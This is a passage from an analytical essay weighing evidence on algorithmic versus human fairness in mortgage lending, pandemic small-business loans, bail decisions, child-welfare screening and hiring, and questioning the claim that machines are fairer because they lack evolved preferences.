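Mortgage lending is a good test of equal treatment because, for many American loans, the lender does not bear the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take on that risk for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers who match on both should therefore cost the lender about the same.

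Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in a 2019 working paper that lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers about 0.08 percentage points more interest on loans to buy a home. The gap was 40% smaller at lenders that used algorithms than at those that dealt with borrowers face to face. However, the version published in 2022 found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for these mortgages, and smaller gaps at the algorithmic lenders only for some government-insured loans.

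An algorithm could produce such a gap without prejudice. If Black and Hispanic borrowers compare fewer offers, perhaps because fewer lenders operate near them, a program that maximises profit will learn to charge them more, and a human loan officer on commission could learn to do the same.

Removing human discretion seems to have helped more with emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The government fully guaranteed these loans, so lenders didn't need to predict who would repay. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned businesses relied especially on automated lenders, and more so in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their procedures, they lent to more Black-owned businesses. Automation also made small loans cheaper to process, which helped Black-owned businesses for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

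### Where the advantages came from

Dietrich's argument implies that machines will be fairer because they lack evolved preferences, but several of their advantages have other explanations. Consistency is the clearest example. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. It copies the patterns in those decisions, including any prejudice that depends on information in the file, but leaves out whatever makes a judge treat two similar files differently, such as mood or the defendant's manner in court.

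Jailing people in the order the artificial judge would have chosen produced about half the improvement that came from predicting defendants' behaviour. Artificial copies of individual judges also did better than real judges, so the improvement did not come only from averaging many opinions. A machine can therefore make better decisions than people while keeping their shared biases. But this result concerns missed court dates, and the artificial judge may have been just as unequal by race as the real ones.

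In Allegheny County, people still made the decisions, and they had evolved preferences. Much of the improvement occurred where the county had made investigation the default, which limited the effect of a screener's own judgment on the result. The program had learned from past removals of children, which were also human decisions. With a different default, or none, its score might have had a much smaller effect on racial gaps.

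The interview program's developers also trained it on human judgments, using more than 125,000 interviews scored by human experts, yet it rated women higher than the recruiters did. The experts may have been fairer than the recruiters, or the transcripts may have left out what the recruiters reacted to. The Danish program also learned from people's responses, but it selected fewer women than recruiters did. Neither program had an evolutionary past, so that alone cannot explain why one rated women higher than recruiters did and the other selected fewer of them.

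The emergency loans are the best evidence that removing human prejudice led to more equal treatment. But automation removes a loan officer's evolved and learned prejudices together. The link with local hostility suggests that some of the prejudice was learned, though a hostile place could also strengthen an evolved readiness to take sides.

To isolate the effect of the decision maker, researchers would at least have to give people and machines the same information, the same goal and enough time. The hiring game with invented villages came close to meeting these conditions, and its results did not favour the machines.
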